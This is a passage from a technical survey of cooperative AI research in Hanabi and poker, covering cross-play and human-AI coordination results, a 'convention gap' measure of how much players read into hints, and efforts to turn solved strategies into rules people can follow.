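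Higher levels help with some partners but not others. With a partner that signals by colour, the average score rises from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With one that signals by rank, it peaks at 15.99 at level 2 and falls to 14.46 at level 4. Level 2 also did best with Clone Bot in three-player games. Each level adds another inference about why partners act as they do, which helps only if the partner's behaviour fits that inference.

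### Human-like partners, shared conventions and more randomness

One set of experiments used Clone Bot as a stand-in for people. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a common test for two-player and three-player Hanabi that also uses stand-ins. They trained human-like agents on a large collection of human games and host them on a controlled system, so developers can test with them but cannot download them. These tests are cheaper and easier to repeat than experiments with people. A good score shows only that an agent works with these imitations, which may not react to an unfamiliar strategy as a person would.

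*Augmenting the Action Space with Conventions to Improve Multi-Agent Cooperation in Hanabi* (2024) adds human conventions to the list of actions an agent can choose, instead of leaving agents to invent their own. Each of these actions spans several turns and multiple players, and it works only if the partners choose to take part. Bredell and colleagues report better scores in both self-play and cross-play.

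An explainer can then name the convention an agent selected, which is much easier than working out what a hint means from thousands of games. But the name describes only the convention's intended meaning. If the agent selects the same convention more often when some other card is playable, its partner could still learn a private meaning in addition to the public one.

*Entropy Is All You Need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (Forkel and colleagues, 2025) changes much less. It uses a standard learning method with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. It reports that agents from separate training runs score higher together than agents trained with earlier methods designed for cross-play.

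The arithmetic of the Action Decoders may explain why this could work. When half of a sender's actions are random, a private meaning that would otherwise be certain has a probability of only 52.5%, while the hint's literal content remains completely reliable. Receivers therefore gain more by relying on literal content early in training, before any code is established. Hu and Foerster wanted the best self-play score, so they had treated the same loss of information as a problem to remove.

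More randomness will not solve every coordination problem. In the lever game, it could stop agents from settling on one of the nine equal levers, but it would not lead them to the lever that pays 0.9. High cross-play scores between runs of one method also do not measure how well the agents would play with partners trained with a different method.

### Near-perfect scores

Ataraxos, whose designers also trained it for Hanabi, shows how high self-play scores have become. Sokota and colleagues tested it over 10,000 games in each condition. The last column gives the scores that Bard and colleagues report for WTFWThat, a hand-written program that encodes information for every player in each hint.

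| Players | Ataraxos without search | Ataraxos, all players searching | Perfect games with search | WTFWThat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.654 | 78% | 19.45 |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.863 | 90% | 24.20 |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.852 | 88% | 24.83 |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.410 | 58% | 24.89 |

Search helps most with five players, where it adds almost a point, but the older program, WTFWThat, still scores higher there. WTFWThat also shows that a program can score high without giving hints that people would find natural. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) observes that rule-based programs like WTFWThat do well with copies of themselves and poorly with other partners.

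A self-play score cannot identify an agent's code because of the symmetry that Other-Play uses. If a two-player agent's hints depend on particular colours, relabelling the colours in the same way for both copies changes what the hints mean but not the average score. A person who had learned the original code would misread the new one. A score of 24.654 is therefore compatible with many codes, and does not show whether a person could follow any of them.

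In the Off-Belief Learning experiments, Other-Play and level 4 have almost equal self-play scores, 24.14 and 24.10, but level 4 scores nearly twice as much when paired with Clone Bot.

Experiments with people gave similar results. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club for the Other-Play study, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. With people it averaged 9.15, and the pairs lost all three lives in 85% of those games.

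Those human averages count the cards played before the third life was lost. Under the published rules, 17 of the self-play agent's 20 games would have scored zero, so its average could not have exceeded 3.75. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 on the card count and lost all its lives in 45% of games. It did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. Leaving out the ties, a result at least this favourable would occur about 0.4% of the time if the agents were equally good. The sample is small, but the self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play within its own family of agents, so good cross-play of that kind does not guarantee good play with people.

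An agent's ability to adapt to a partner's code needs a separate test. During self-play, the partner always uses the current version of the agent's own code, so the agent gains nothing by learning to notice a different one. Off-Belief Learning does not add this ability either. Hu and colleagues note that their method does not capture how people adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game.

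Bard and colleagues propose letting an agent observe ten games between copies of an unfamiliar partner before it plays one game with that partner. Their own agents could not use such examples. With human partners, researchers could check whether scores improve over several games, but the person might be the one learning. Comparing the agent with a version that cannot carry anything over between games would help to distinguish the agent's learning from the person's.

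## Measuring how much Hanabi partners read into a hint

A low cross-play score shows that two Hanabi agents misunderstand each other, but not which hints they misread. Researchers have looked for the source of the misunderstanding by comparing the agents' choices. More recently, they have compared how often plays fail with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning.

### Comparing the agents' choices

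In *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, Jeon and Kim (2023) gave pairs of agents the same positions and counted how often they chose different actions. Their formula counts each disagreement as 2, so two agents that disagree in three of five positions have a behavioural difference of 6.

They trained eleven copies of Rainbow, the agent that had learned nearly the same strategy in every run of an earlier study. Most of the copies played reasonably well together, but agent 7 averaged 19.58 points with itself and failed with the others. Across the pairings, behavioural difference and score had a correlation of −0.978, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Agent 7 may account for much of this. Its ten pairings, out of 55, combine large differences with low scores, which could produce a strong correlation even if difference and score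 were only weakly related in the other 45.

When Jeon and Kim paired the Rainbow agents with six rule-based programs, the correlation weakened to −0.554. They attribute this to the narrow range of scores, since no pairing averaged more than 7.29 points.

The count also treats all disagreements alike. Two agents that discard different useless cards do no harm, but playing a card that the partner wanted discarded can lose the team a life. The count doesn't show what an agent took a hint to mean, either. Jeon and Kim compared two Rainbow agents against 16 hand-written rules, using 1,000 positions in which each rule applied. Neither agent followed any of the rules more than half the time.

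*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) had already shown that Rainbow has trouble with such partners. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues trained Rainbow agents with rule-based partners and analysed how the agents communicated. Most of the Rainbow agents learned to play well only with their training partners, but training with one particular partner led to a much more general policy. The project's code page, *hanabi ad hoc learning*, lists measures such as communicativeness, information per play, and the numbers of correct and incorrect plays.

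These measures describe an agent's style in more detail than a count of disagreements does. But the number of correct plays does not distinguish plays that were certain to succeed from plays that depended on a guess about why the partner gave a hint.

### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues separate them by calculating a literal failure probability before each play. This is the chance that the card will not fit on the stacks, given only the content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap compares these predictions with what happened:

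gap = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_N) / N − (y₁ + y₂ + ... + y_N) / N

N is the number of plays, p is the literal failure probability of each play, and y is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If p averages 40% but 20% of the plays fail, the gap is +20 percentage points.

In the worked example, hints have shown that one of the player's cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. No hint restricts the player's other cards.

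| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

The eight unseen copies are equally likely, and three of them, the red 2 and both blue 4s, would be playable. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. A success in this position contributes +62.5 percentage points to the average, and a failure contributes −37.5. If such plays fail five times in eight, the contributions cancel out.

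Hints about the player's other cards can change the answer. If they had identified another card in the same hand as the last unseen red 2, only seven copies would remain possible, two of them playable, and the failure probability would rise to 5/7. The full calculation therefore covers the whole hand:

p = (weight of the possible hands in which the played card does not fit) / (weight of all possible hands)

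The weight of a hand is the number of ways to deal it from the unseen copies. Treating each card separately would have raised the gap for human pairs from 26.2 to 28.2 percentage points.

### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the population gap, the value that the gap approaches over many games, is zero under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
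2. The partner's choices convey only their literal content. The hidden cards can affect the probability of a choice only through its visible result, such as which cards a hint points out.
3. The receiver, meaning the player whose plays are under study, acts only on what the game has shown.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. It considers every order of the deck that fits the record of a game up to one of the receiver's plays. These orders were equally likely before the game. Under the second condition, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices with each of them. Under the third, the same is true of the receiver's choices, including which card to play. The orders are therefore still equally likely given the whole record, as the literal calculation assumes. The failure probability it gives is therefore correct, so the difference between p and y averages zero.

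In the worked example, suppose the partner would have given the hint only if the card was playable. Then the card can't be one of the five unplayable copies and the play cannot fail, but the literal failure probability is still 62.5%. The gap for such plays is +62.5 percentage points.

The second condition is strict enough that a partner picking at random among all legal hints does not meet it. A hand with two colours allows fewer hints than a hand with five, so each hint is more likely. In simulations, these partners produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points. A partner can meet the condition by picking one of the receiver's cards at random and naming its colour or rank.

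To check the calculation, the team simulated twelve combinations of players that met all three conditions. Across 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.02. When the team divided the plays into 74 groups, the gap differed from zero at the usual 5% significance level in seven of them, although chance alone would produce about four. One of these differences appeared again in six further runs, but not in a separate test of 200,000 games with independently written code. The team has not explained this difference. The largest estimate for that group was under half a percentage point, so it would barely affect the results for human players.

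A nonzero population gap means at least one condition fails, but a condition can also fail when the gap is zero. For example, an agent that plays only cards it knows to be playable has a gap of exactly zero, however much its partner's choices reveal.

### Results for people and rule-based agents

The games between people came from hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. Fukushima and colleagues started with its 1,500 most recent standard two-player games in February 2026 and removed unfinished games and those with suspected bots, which left 425. The human-AI games came from a study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with one of three programs. For the games between AIs, Fukushima's team simulated seven rule-based agents in every pairing.

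| | Human pairs | Humans with an AI partner | Rule-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 9,017 | 15,472 | 62,479 |
| Average literal failure probability | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Plays that failed | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Gap (percentage points) | +26.2 | +16.4 | −0.6 |
| 95% interval | 24.5 to 27.8 | 15.0 to 17.8 | −2.2 to 0.2 |
| Plays with no literal risk | 42.1% | 35.1% | 81.7% |
| Gap on the other plays | +45.2 | +25.2 | −3.5 |

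The intervals allow for similarities between plays by the same person or agent, but seven agents are too few for a reliable interval.

The result for human pairs describes people who know a taught system of conventions, which the hanab.live community publishes. The game records also can't rule out that partners chatted or took clues from how long the other hesitated, either of which would break the third condition. In the human-AI games, two participants made 53% of the plays, but giving each participant equal weight lowers the gap only slightly, to +14.6.

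The result for rule-based agents comes mainly from their caution. Four of the seven never play a card that could fail. Two others, Piers and Van den Bergh, take a risk on about 30% of their plays. The gaps on those plays are +0.04 and +1.4, and both intervals include zero. The seventh, Flawed, will play a card with only a 25% chance of success. It failed 47.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 41.8%.

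In human pairs, most of the gap came from cards that exactly one hint had pointed to. These made up 65% of plays and failed 5.5% of the time instead of the predicted 41.1%. Cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time instead of 68.5%. When people played with AI partners, cards that no hint had pointed to failed more often than predicted, 84.3% of the time instead of 72.2%. This may be because the AI partners pointed out playable cards whenever they could, so the cards they left out were less likely to be playable.

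### How the AI partner changes the gap

People played with three programs. Outer gives hints that give its partner new information. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

| AI partner | Literal failure probability of human plays | Human plays that failed | Gap | Failures when a person played right after its hint |
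|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners, but many more of those risks failed with Outer. Only 43.5% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. Outer's hints still contained the most literal information as measured by the share of possible cards ruled out across the whole hand, 39% compared with about 36% for the others.

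The difference also appears when comparing the same person's games with different partners. All 22 people who played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Of the 21 who played at least three each with Intentional and Outer, 20 had a larger gap with Intentional. Which of Full and Intentional has the larger gap depends on how the participants are weighted, so Fukushima and colleagues do not rank them.

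Among the programs, Full's plays had a gap of +16.9, which suggests that the human hints conveyed more than their literal content. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card that could fail, so their gaps of zero are not evidence either way.

### The gap across Off-Belief Learning levels

In Off-Belief Learning, level 1 agents interpret past actions literally, and higher-level agents infer more from them. Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games at each level.

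| Level | Literal failure probability | Plays that failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Agents at each level chose plays with more literal risk than agents one level below, yet those at levels 2 to 5 failed less than half as often as those at level 1. The small gap at level 1 is probably real, since its 95% interval is 1.3 to 1.8. Level 1 agents still choose their hints for a purpose, so which hints they give depends on the hidden cards.

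The table uses one trained model per level. Fukushima and Puphal later tested five models at each of levels 2 to 5, and the gap rose with level in all five sets.

### Signalling and listening

The convention gap is more relevant to positive signalling by the sender than to positive listening by the receiver, to use Lowe and colleagues' terms. If the shuffle is fair and the receiver uses only the game record, a nonzero population gap is evidence of positive signalling beyond literal content, but it does not show that the receiver understood the signal. In one simulation, a receiver that simply played the hinted card had a gap of up to +15.5 with a partner that hinted playable cards.

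We can learn more about the receiver from the cards that people passed over. On each turn when someone in a human pair played a card, Fukushima and colleagues identified the card in that hand with the lowest literal failure probability. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the cards people played, even though the played cards had a slightly higher literal failure probability. The time since a hint also helped to predict which card a person would play, and people favoured recently hinted cards. Both results suggest that people used more than the literal probability, although they may have chosen cards for reasons other than what they read into a hint, such as a card's rank.

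With Outer, people also passed over safer-looking cards but gained little by it. The cards they played failed 34.4% of the time, and the safest-looking cards would have failed 35.8%. People may have looked for a purpose in hints that Outer had not chosen for any purpose.

A stronger test of how much an agent reads into a hint keeps the receiver the same and changes the partner. When a level 5 agent plays a card straight after another level 5 agent has named the card's colour, the play fails about 0.8% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal found that with a level 1 partner, the failure rate was 13.3%. The level 5 agent still treated the colour hint as meaning "playable", which a level 1 agent's hint does not reliably mean. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, compared with 21.09 for two level 1 agents.

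The gap alone is not enough to identify a particular convention. The receiver may treat hints as instructions, the partner may have adapted to the receiver's fixed habit, or the receiver may have learned which of the partner's hints tend to precede successful plays.

The gap also doesn't measure an amount of information. A signal that a card is certainly playable adds 62.5 percentage points in the worked example, but would add only 10 if the literal failure probability were already 10%. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. When level 1 played with level 5, its overall gap was +0.1, but this combined −19.5 on cards no hint had pointed to with +2.5 on cards hinted once and +0.3 on cards hinted more often.

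A larger gap does not mean better play either. Human pairs have a larger gap than Level 5 but average fewer points, 18.5 compared with 24.16. Full failed on 15.4% of its own plays, while Intentional, which has a gap of zero, almost never failed.

### Which conventions players use, and when

To find out where the gap comes from, Fukushima and Puphal grouped plays by six features, including the partner's last action, the hints the played card had received and its position in the hand. They formed the groups from half of the games and measured the gaps in the other half, so that a chance pattern in the first half would not count as a result.

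The table uses broader groups. Each entry gives the share of plays in a situation, followed by the gap.

| Situation | Level 5 | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Played straight after a colour hint on the card | 40.4%, +40.3 | 29.0%, +40.9 |
| Played straight after a rank hint on the card | 24.3%, +11.9 | 24.5%, +20.1 |
| Hinted earlier | 33.7%, +6.4 | 41.1%, +16.8 |
| Never hinted, newest card | 0.8%, +23.5 | 2.9%, +48.8 |
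| Never hinted, older card | 0.7%, +18.3 | 2.5%, +43.2 |

The higher levels have learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable, and this convention produces three-quarters of level 5's gap. A colour hint does not reveal the card's rank, so playing the card at once should fail 41.1% of the time, but it fails only 0.8% of the time. At level 1, the gap in the same situation is only +1.0.

Broad groups can hide strong conventions. The "hinted earlier" group includes cards whose colour and rank the player already knows, which have a gap of zero. It also includes cards that the player waits at least one turn to play, knowing only their colour. For level 5, those plays have a gap of +62.2, so the meaning of a colour hint does not fade when the player waits.

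People differ most from the agents after a hint about another card. In 193 plays, a person played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about a different one. The literal failure probability of these plays averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. This matches the finesse, a convention the hanab.live community teaches, where a player uses a hint about one card to tell the partner to play another from an agreed position. Level 5 seldom makes such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents whose beliefs rest on a fixed earlier policy may be unable to develop this kind of hint.

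They also conclude that people and agents are similar in the conventions they share. In ten situations, the human gap differed from level 1's by an average of 15.9 percentage points and from level 2's by only 4.1. This result is less informative because they had already removed the 11 of 21 situations in which the human gap was larger than every level's.

The timing of the gap is similar for people and agents. Level 5's gap grows from +6.8 in the first five turns to +36.7 around turn 20, then falls. Its failure rate stays between 1.9% and 3.2%, so the change comes from how much literal risk it takes. The human gap peaks at a similar +39.2. It is already +18.3 in the first five turns, as one would expect from people who learned their conventions before the game.

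The human pattern also appeared in a second collection of 1,752 games, where the overall gap was +27.6 and the gaps by situation had a correlation of 0.97 with those in the first collection. Both collections come from the same website and community, so the agreement does not show that other Hanabi players use these conventions.

### Blocking a convention

A large gap shows that an agent succeeds in a situation more often than the literal information predicts, but not that its score depends on that situation. To test this dependence, Fukushima and Puphal made level 5 agents take their next-best action whenever their preferred action was a play of a chosen kind. Because blocking any common play disrupts the game, they also blocked random plays at a matching rate and compared the drops in score.

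The group that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays. Blocking these plays lowered the average score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The 95% interval for the remaining 0.12-point loss runs from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.01, so the test does not clearly show that this convention matters by itself.

Blocking the eight largest groups together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each group separately add up to only 0.77. Fukushima and Puphal's explanation is that agents can move a blocked convention to another situation. When they blocked every play made straight after a colour hint on the card, the score fell by 2.03 points, and many of the same plays reappeared a turn later. When they stopped the agents from ever playing a card with only its colour hinted, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank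 to +3.5.

The delayed plays are good evidence that conventions can move, but the points lost are harder to interpret. Comparing 1.84 with 0.77 does not subtract the points lost to disruption, which might grow faster than the number of blocked plays. The random tests blocked at most about 3.8 plays per game, fewer than the joint test required. A linear extrapolation of their results attributes 0.81 of the 1.84 points to the conventions themselves, with an interval of 0.44 to 1.19. Random blocking at the joint test's rate would check whether the loss does grow linearly.

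The falls of 2.03 and 5.77 points also have no matching random test. Level 5 makes about ten plays per game right after a colour hint on the card played. If each random block lowered the score by as much as in the largest random test, ten would lower it by roughly 0.7 points, so disruption could account for about a third of the smaller fall.

The agents did not retrain after the blocks. With more training they might find other ways to convey the same information, so the drops in performance apply only to these fixed policies. This method could not test the finesse, because the agents hardly ever use it.

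### Whether imitations keep human conventions

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether stand-ins for human players keep human conventions. They trained a network to imitate 1,700 human games and paired it with a level 5 agent. When the network played its newest card straight after a colour hint on that card, its gap was +59.9, about the same as the level 5 agent's. But when the colour hint pointed to a different card, the network's gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people.

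An imitation of level 5, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of the original's pattern (correlation 0.93). The method can therefore copy common conventions from a small set of games, but it lost the rare ones that distinguish people from the agents. An agent could score well with this human imitation and still misread a person's finesse. The stand-ins in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge learned from 147,621 games and then trained further through self-play, so they may have kept more of the rare conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

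## Turning strategies into rules people can follow

The convention gap can show that Hanabi players treat a colour hint as a signal to play, but a newcomer still needs to know what to do on the next turn. A short rule could help if it works and people can remember it. Poker researchers have looked for such rules in solved games and built a program from readable parts. Hanabi researchers have written rules by hand, fitted a simple model to one person's choices, and trained agents to follow a convention stated in words.

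### Short rules from solved poker games

In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) studied a game with ten cards, numbered 1 to 10. Each player antes $0.50 and receives one card. The first player bets any multiple of $0.10 from $0 to $3, and the second player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The chance of receiving each card varies between versions of the game, much as a hold'em player's likely hands vary with the earlier betting.

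When every card is equally likely, one equilibrium strategy for the first player is:

| Card | Bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 (9% of the time), $0.60 (27%) or $1.80 (64%) |
| 2 | Nothing (66%), $0.30 (23%) or $0.60 (11%) |
| 3 to 6 | Nothing |
| 7 | $0.10 |
| 8 | $0.30 |
| 9 | $0.60 |
| 10 | $1.80 |

As in Kuhn poker, a player bluffs with the worst card at a rate that depends on how often they bet with a strong one. An opponent who calls $1.80 stands to win $2.80, so calling breaks even if there are 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64, bluffs for every bet with the 10.

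Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 versions of this game with random card probabilities. They then trained decision trees on the solutions. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation. The questions used the chance of each player holding a given card or lower, and where the player's own card fell in that distribution. From a tree with four levels of questions, they derived two rules:

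- **80-20 rule:** If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, check or make an extremely small bet.
- **All-in rule:** If your hand beats 95% of the opponent's possible hands, and at least 10% of those hands are strong, bet everything.

The "extremely small bet" comes from a branch where the recommended bet is about $0.19. That is not a legal bet in this game, so the figure is presumably an average of many checks and a few larger bets.

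In the equal-chances game, the rules leave out much of the equilibrium strategy. An 8 beats seven of the nine other cards, or 78%, so a player following the 80-20 rule would check or make a tiny bet, while the equilibrium bet is $0.30. With a 10, a player following the all-in rule would bet $3 instead of $1.80. Neither rule covers a 1, a 2 or a 9, so players can't use them to decide when to bluff. If a player went all in with the 10 and never bluffed, an informed opponent would fold every time, and the player would win only the antes with the 10.

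A later version of the study found that trees with at most five levels had an exploitability of $0.09 to $0.21 per hand. That is small compared with the maximum bet of $3, but it is 9% to 21% of the $1 starting pot. The figures are for whole trees, not the two rules alone, and a whole tree can contain 32 recommendations.

*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) examines how often to call a bet. Many strong players use the minimum defence frequency, M = P / (P + b), where P is the pot and b is the bet. Against a half-pot bet, M is two-thirds. If a player calls less often than this, the opponent can profit by bluffing with every weak hand.

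The formula ignores the possibility that the bettor usually has the better hand. In the extreme case where the bettor always holds a 10 and the other player always holds a 1, the other player should never call. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added the bettor's range advantage, R, which is the probability that the bettor has the better hand plus half the probability of a tie. After solving 100,000 random games for each of three bet sizes, they proposed this rule:

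calling frequency = the smaller of M and (M − R/2 + 1/4)

When the ranges are evenly matched, R is 50% and the rule gives a calling frequency of M. Every 10 percentage points of range advantage above 50% lowers that frequency by five points. Against a half-pot bet from a player with a range advantage of 70%, the calling frequency is about 57%.

The typical (root-mean-square) error in calling frequency is 9.3 percentage points for M alone and 5.7 for the new rule. A six-term formula reduced the error to 3.8 points, but few people could use it at a poker table. The study does not convert these errors into money. The new rule also doesn't specify which hands to call with, so the player still has to rank them.

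Both studies tested their rules against computed solutions and did not teach the rules to players. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, which also looks for strategies people can carry out, leaves experiments with human subjects to future research.

### A hold'em program made of decision trees

The designers of one program for full heads-up no-limit hold'em put readable parts inside the solving process. They worked in three steps:

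1. **Describe each hand in readable numbers.** The numbered card groups in many poker programs reveal little about the hands in them. This program uses equity, the chance of beating a random opposing hand once all the shared cards are out, plus half the chance of a tie. A pair of kings has an equity of 82.5% before the flop. For each later round, the program calculates how equity would change with every possible set of new shared cards, and records nine or ten points along that spread. Four more numbers give the opponent's bets in each round.
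2. **Solve a smaller game.** The designers ran a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation, treating hands with identical numbers as the same hand and allowing only a few bet sizes.
3. **Fit a tree to the solution.** They trained one decision tree for each betting round, with up to 15 questions on any path. An ordinary method picks the questions one at a time from the top. Theirs, called optimal classification trees, chooses all of them together.

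They also fitted other models to the same solution and played 150,000 hands between each pair of programs. The table gives the margins in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot is the older champion that GTO Wizard beat by 194.

| Program | Margin against Slumbot | Margin against the optimal tree |
|---|---|---|
| Solved strategy, stored as a table | 19.9 ± 5.5 | 12.8 ± 3.5 |
| Neural network | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 6.4 ± 2.0 |
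| Boosted trees (thousands of trees combined) | 16.1 ± 3.5 | 4.5 ± 2.5 |
| Optimal tree | 9.8 ± 4.0 | – |
| Ordinary tree | −8.9 ± 4.5 | −13.5 ± 4.0 |

The size of these margins is uncertain because the designers also state that the optimal tree won $2.60 per hand with a $100 big blind, which would be 26 thousandths of a big blind instead of 9.8. The order of the programs is the same either way. Turning the solved strategy into a tree made it weaker. The tree still beat Slumbot, but by far less than GTO Wizard did.

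A person could inspect this strategy but could hardly play it. There is one tree for each round, and a tree with 15 levels can have 32,768 endings. One question before the flop is whether the 60th percentile of the hand's equity on the river reaches 76.5%. If it does, the program raises by twice the pot, and otherwise it calls. To find the answer, a player would have to consider more than two million possible sets of shared cards. The designers say that the deep trees and the percentiles keep the program from being fully interpretable.

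Players can still memorise parts of the strategy, such as the chart of hands it folds immediately, which never include two cards of the same suit. Professionals also study with solvers this way, according to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*. They memorise the recommendations for simple, common situations and draw general lessons from the rarer ones.

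The path through a tree accurately shows how the program reached its move, but the designers sometimes add a reason of their own. On one path, the program has a mediocre hand that could improve. It folds if the opponent has bet more than a set amount, and otherwise goes all in. The designers explain that the program bluffs because the opponent has not bet too confidently, but the tree checks only the amount bet, not confidence. The path also doesn't show that the program would make the same bet with strong hands.

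The tree's inputs also limit it. They include how much the opponent bet in each round but not the order of the bets, so a single large bet looks the same as a small bet followed by a raise to the same total. The trees played worse when the designers added more detail about the betting.

### Ordered rules in Hanabi

Many hand-written Hanabi agents work through a list of rules and follow the first one that applies. A simple agent might use this list:

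1. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
2. If there is a hint token, point out a card that the partner can play.
3. If all eight hint tokens are available, give any hint.
4. Discard a card that is certain to be useless.
5. Discard the oldest card.

We can explain a move by naming the rule that produced it and showing why the earlier rules did not apply. If this agent discards its oldest card, it had no card it was certain it could play, either no useful card to point out or no hint token to do so, and no card it could safely discard. This explanation is complete because nothing else affects the choice.

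The order of the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. If the agent discarded useless cards before giving hints, it would save tokens, but its partner would wait longer for hints. The last rule guarantees a move when no earlier rule applies, but not necessarily a good one. The oldest card might be the only 5 of its colour, and discarding it would make a perfect score impossible.

### From a model of human choices to advice

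An ordered list cannot weigh a small chance of a large gain against a certain small one. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes a Hanabi agent called Cyclone that can. It gives each action a value:

value = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ... + h₁₂w₁₂

Each h describes one effect of the action, usually as a probability, such as the chance of playing a card that fits. Each w is the weight Cyclone gives that effect. Kantack drew up the twelve effects with the help of intermediate Hanabi players. Cyclone chooses the action with the highest value, based only on the action's immediate consequences.

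Suppose playing a playable card has a weight of 1 and discarding a safe card has a weight of 0.1. If a card is safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable, playing it is worth 0.5 and discarding it is worth 0.1, so Cyclone plays it. With a discard weight of 0.6, Cyclone would discard it instead.

Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the weights until the agent agreed with 64.2% of them. He then trained another version to play well with this "human-like" one. Some of the weights changed considerably:

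| Effect of the action | Human-like version | Version trained as its partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partner plays a playable card | 1.5 | 10 |
| The agent plays a card that a hint singled out | 3 | 1.5 |
| The agent's hint singles out an unplayable card | 0 | −5 |
| The agent discards a safe card | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The weights show how the trained partner adapted. The human-like version doesn't avoid hints that single out unplayable cards, so its partner learned to rely less on such hints. The partner also learned to avoid giving them. Kantack suggests that the partner discards more so that the human doesn't have to.

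The trained partner won a 2021 competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where agents teamed up with 21 people they had not played with before. It averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent based on Off-Belief Learning. The evidence that it models human choices is weaker, because all 376 decisions came from one player and Kantack measured the 64.2% agreement on the same decisions he had used to choose the weights.

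Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, used the same kind of model to generate advice. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with the weights of a successful agent, and record what a person chooses in a set of positions.
2. Wherever the agent disagrees, find a small change in its action values that would make the person's choice come out on top.
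3. Calculate the changes in weights that best reproduce those new values across all the positions.
4. Drop the least important changes, as long as the adjusted agent still agrees with the person often enough.
5. Reverse the remaining changes and give them to the person as advice.

If the agent would have to value safe discards less in order to play like the person, the advice is to value them more.

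Kantack and colleagues give people corrections instead of target weights because people may not know how they currently decide. The team's first set of weights was meant to describe how humans decide, but it needed large changes before it could predict their actual choices. A player who wrongly believes they already give safe discards a weight of 0.8 would learn nothing from being told to use 0.8, but would still benefit from being told to value safe discards more.

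Different sets of weights can describe the same strategy. Doubling all twelve, for example, leaves every decision unchanged. The team saw something similar when they trained a copy of an agent with its discard weight raised from 0.8 to 10. After 40 rounds of advice, the copy agreed with 68% of the recorded human decisions. Its discard weight fell but did not appear to settle at 0.8, and other weights that had not needed correction drifted from their starting values.

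The trainee was a program, so it applied each correction exactly. The experiment does not show whether a person could do the same, or would play better as a result.

### Putting the convention into words before training

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) chose an agent's convention in advance instead of working it out after training. In one version, they instructed the agent to play the cards its partner identifies by colour, and otherwise to consider giving colour hints. In another, they replaced colour with rank.

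A language model turns the instruction into a preference for certain actions. It receives the instruction, the partner's last action and a question such as whether to play a particular card. If the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" as the next word, the action scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the preference.

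During training, the agent usually selects the action with the highest value of:

Q(a) + λ log p(a)

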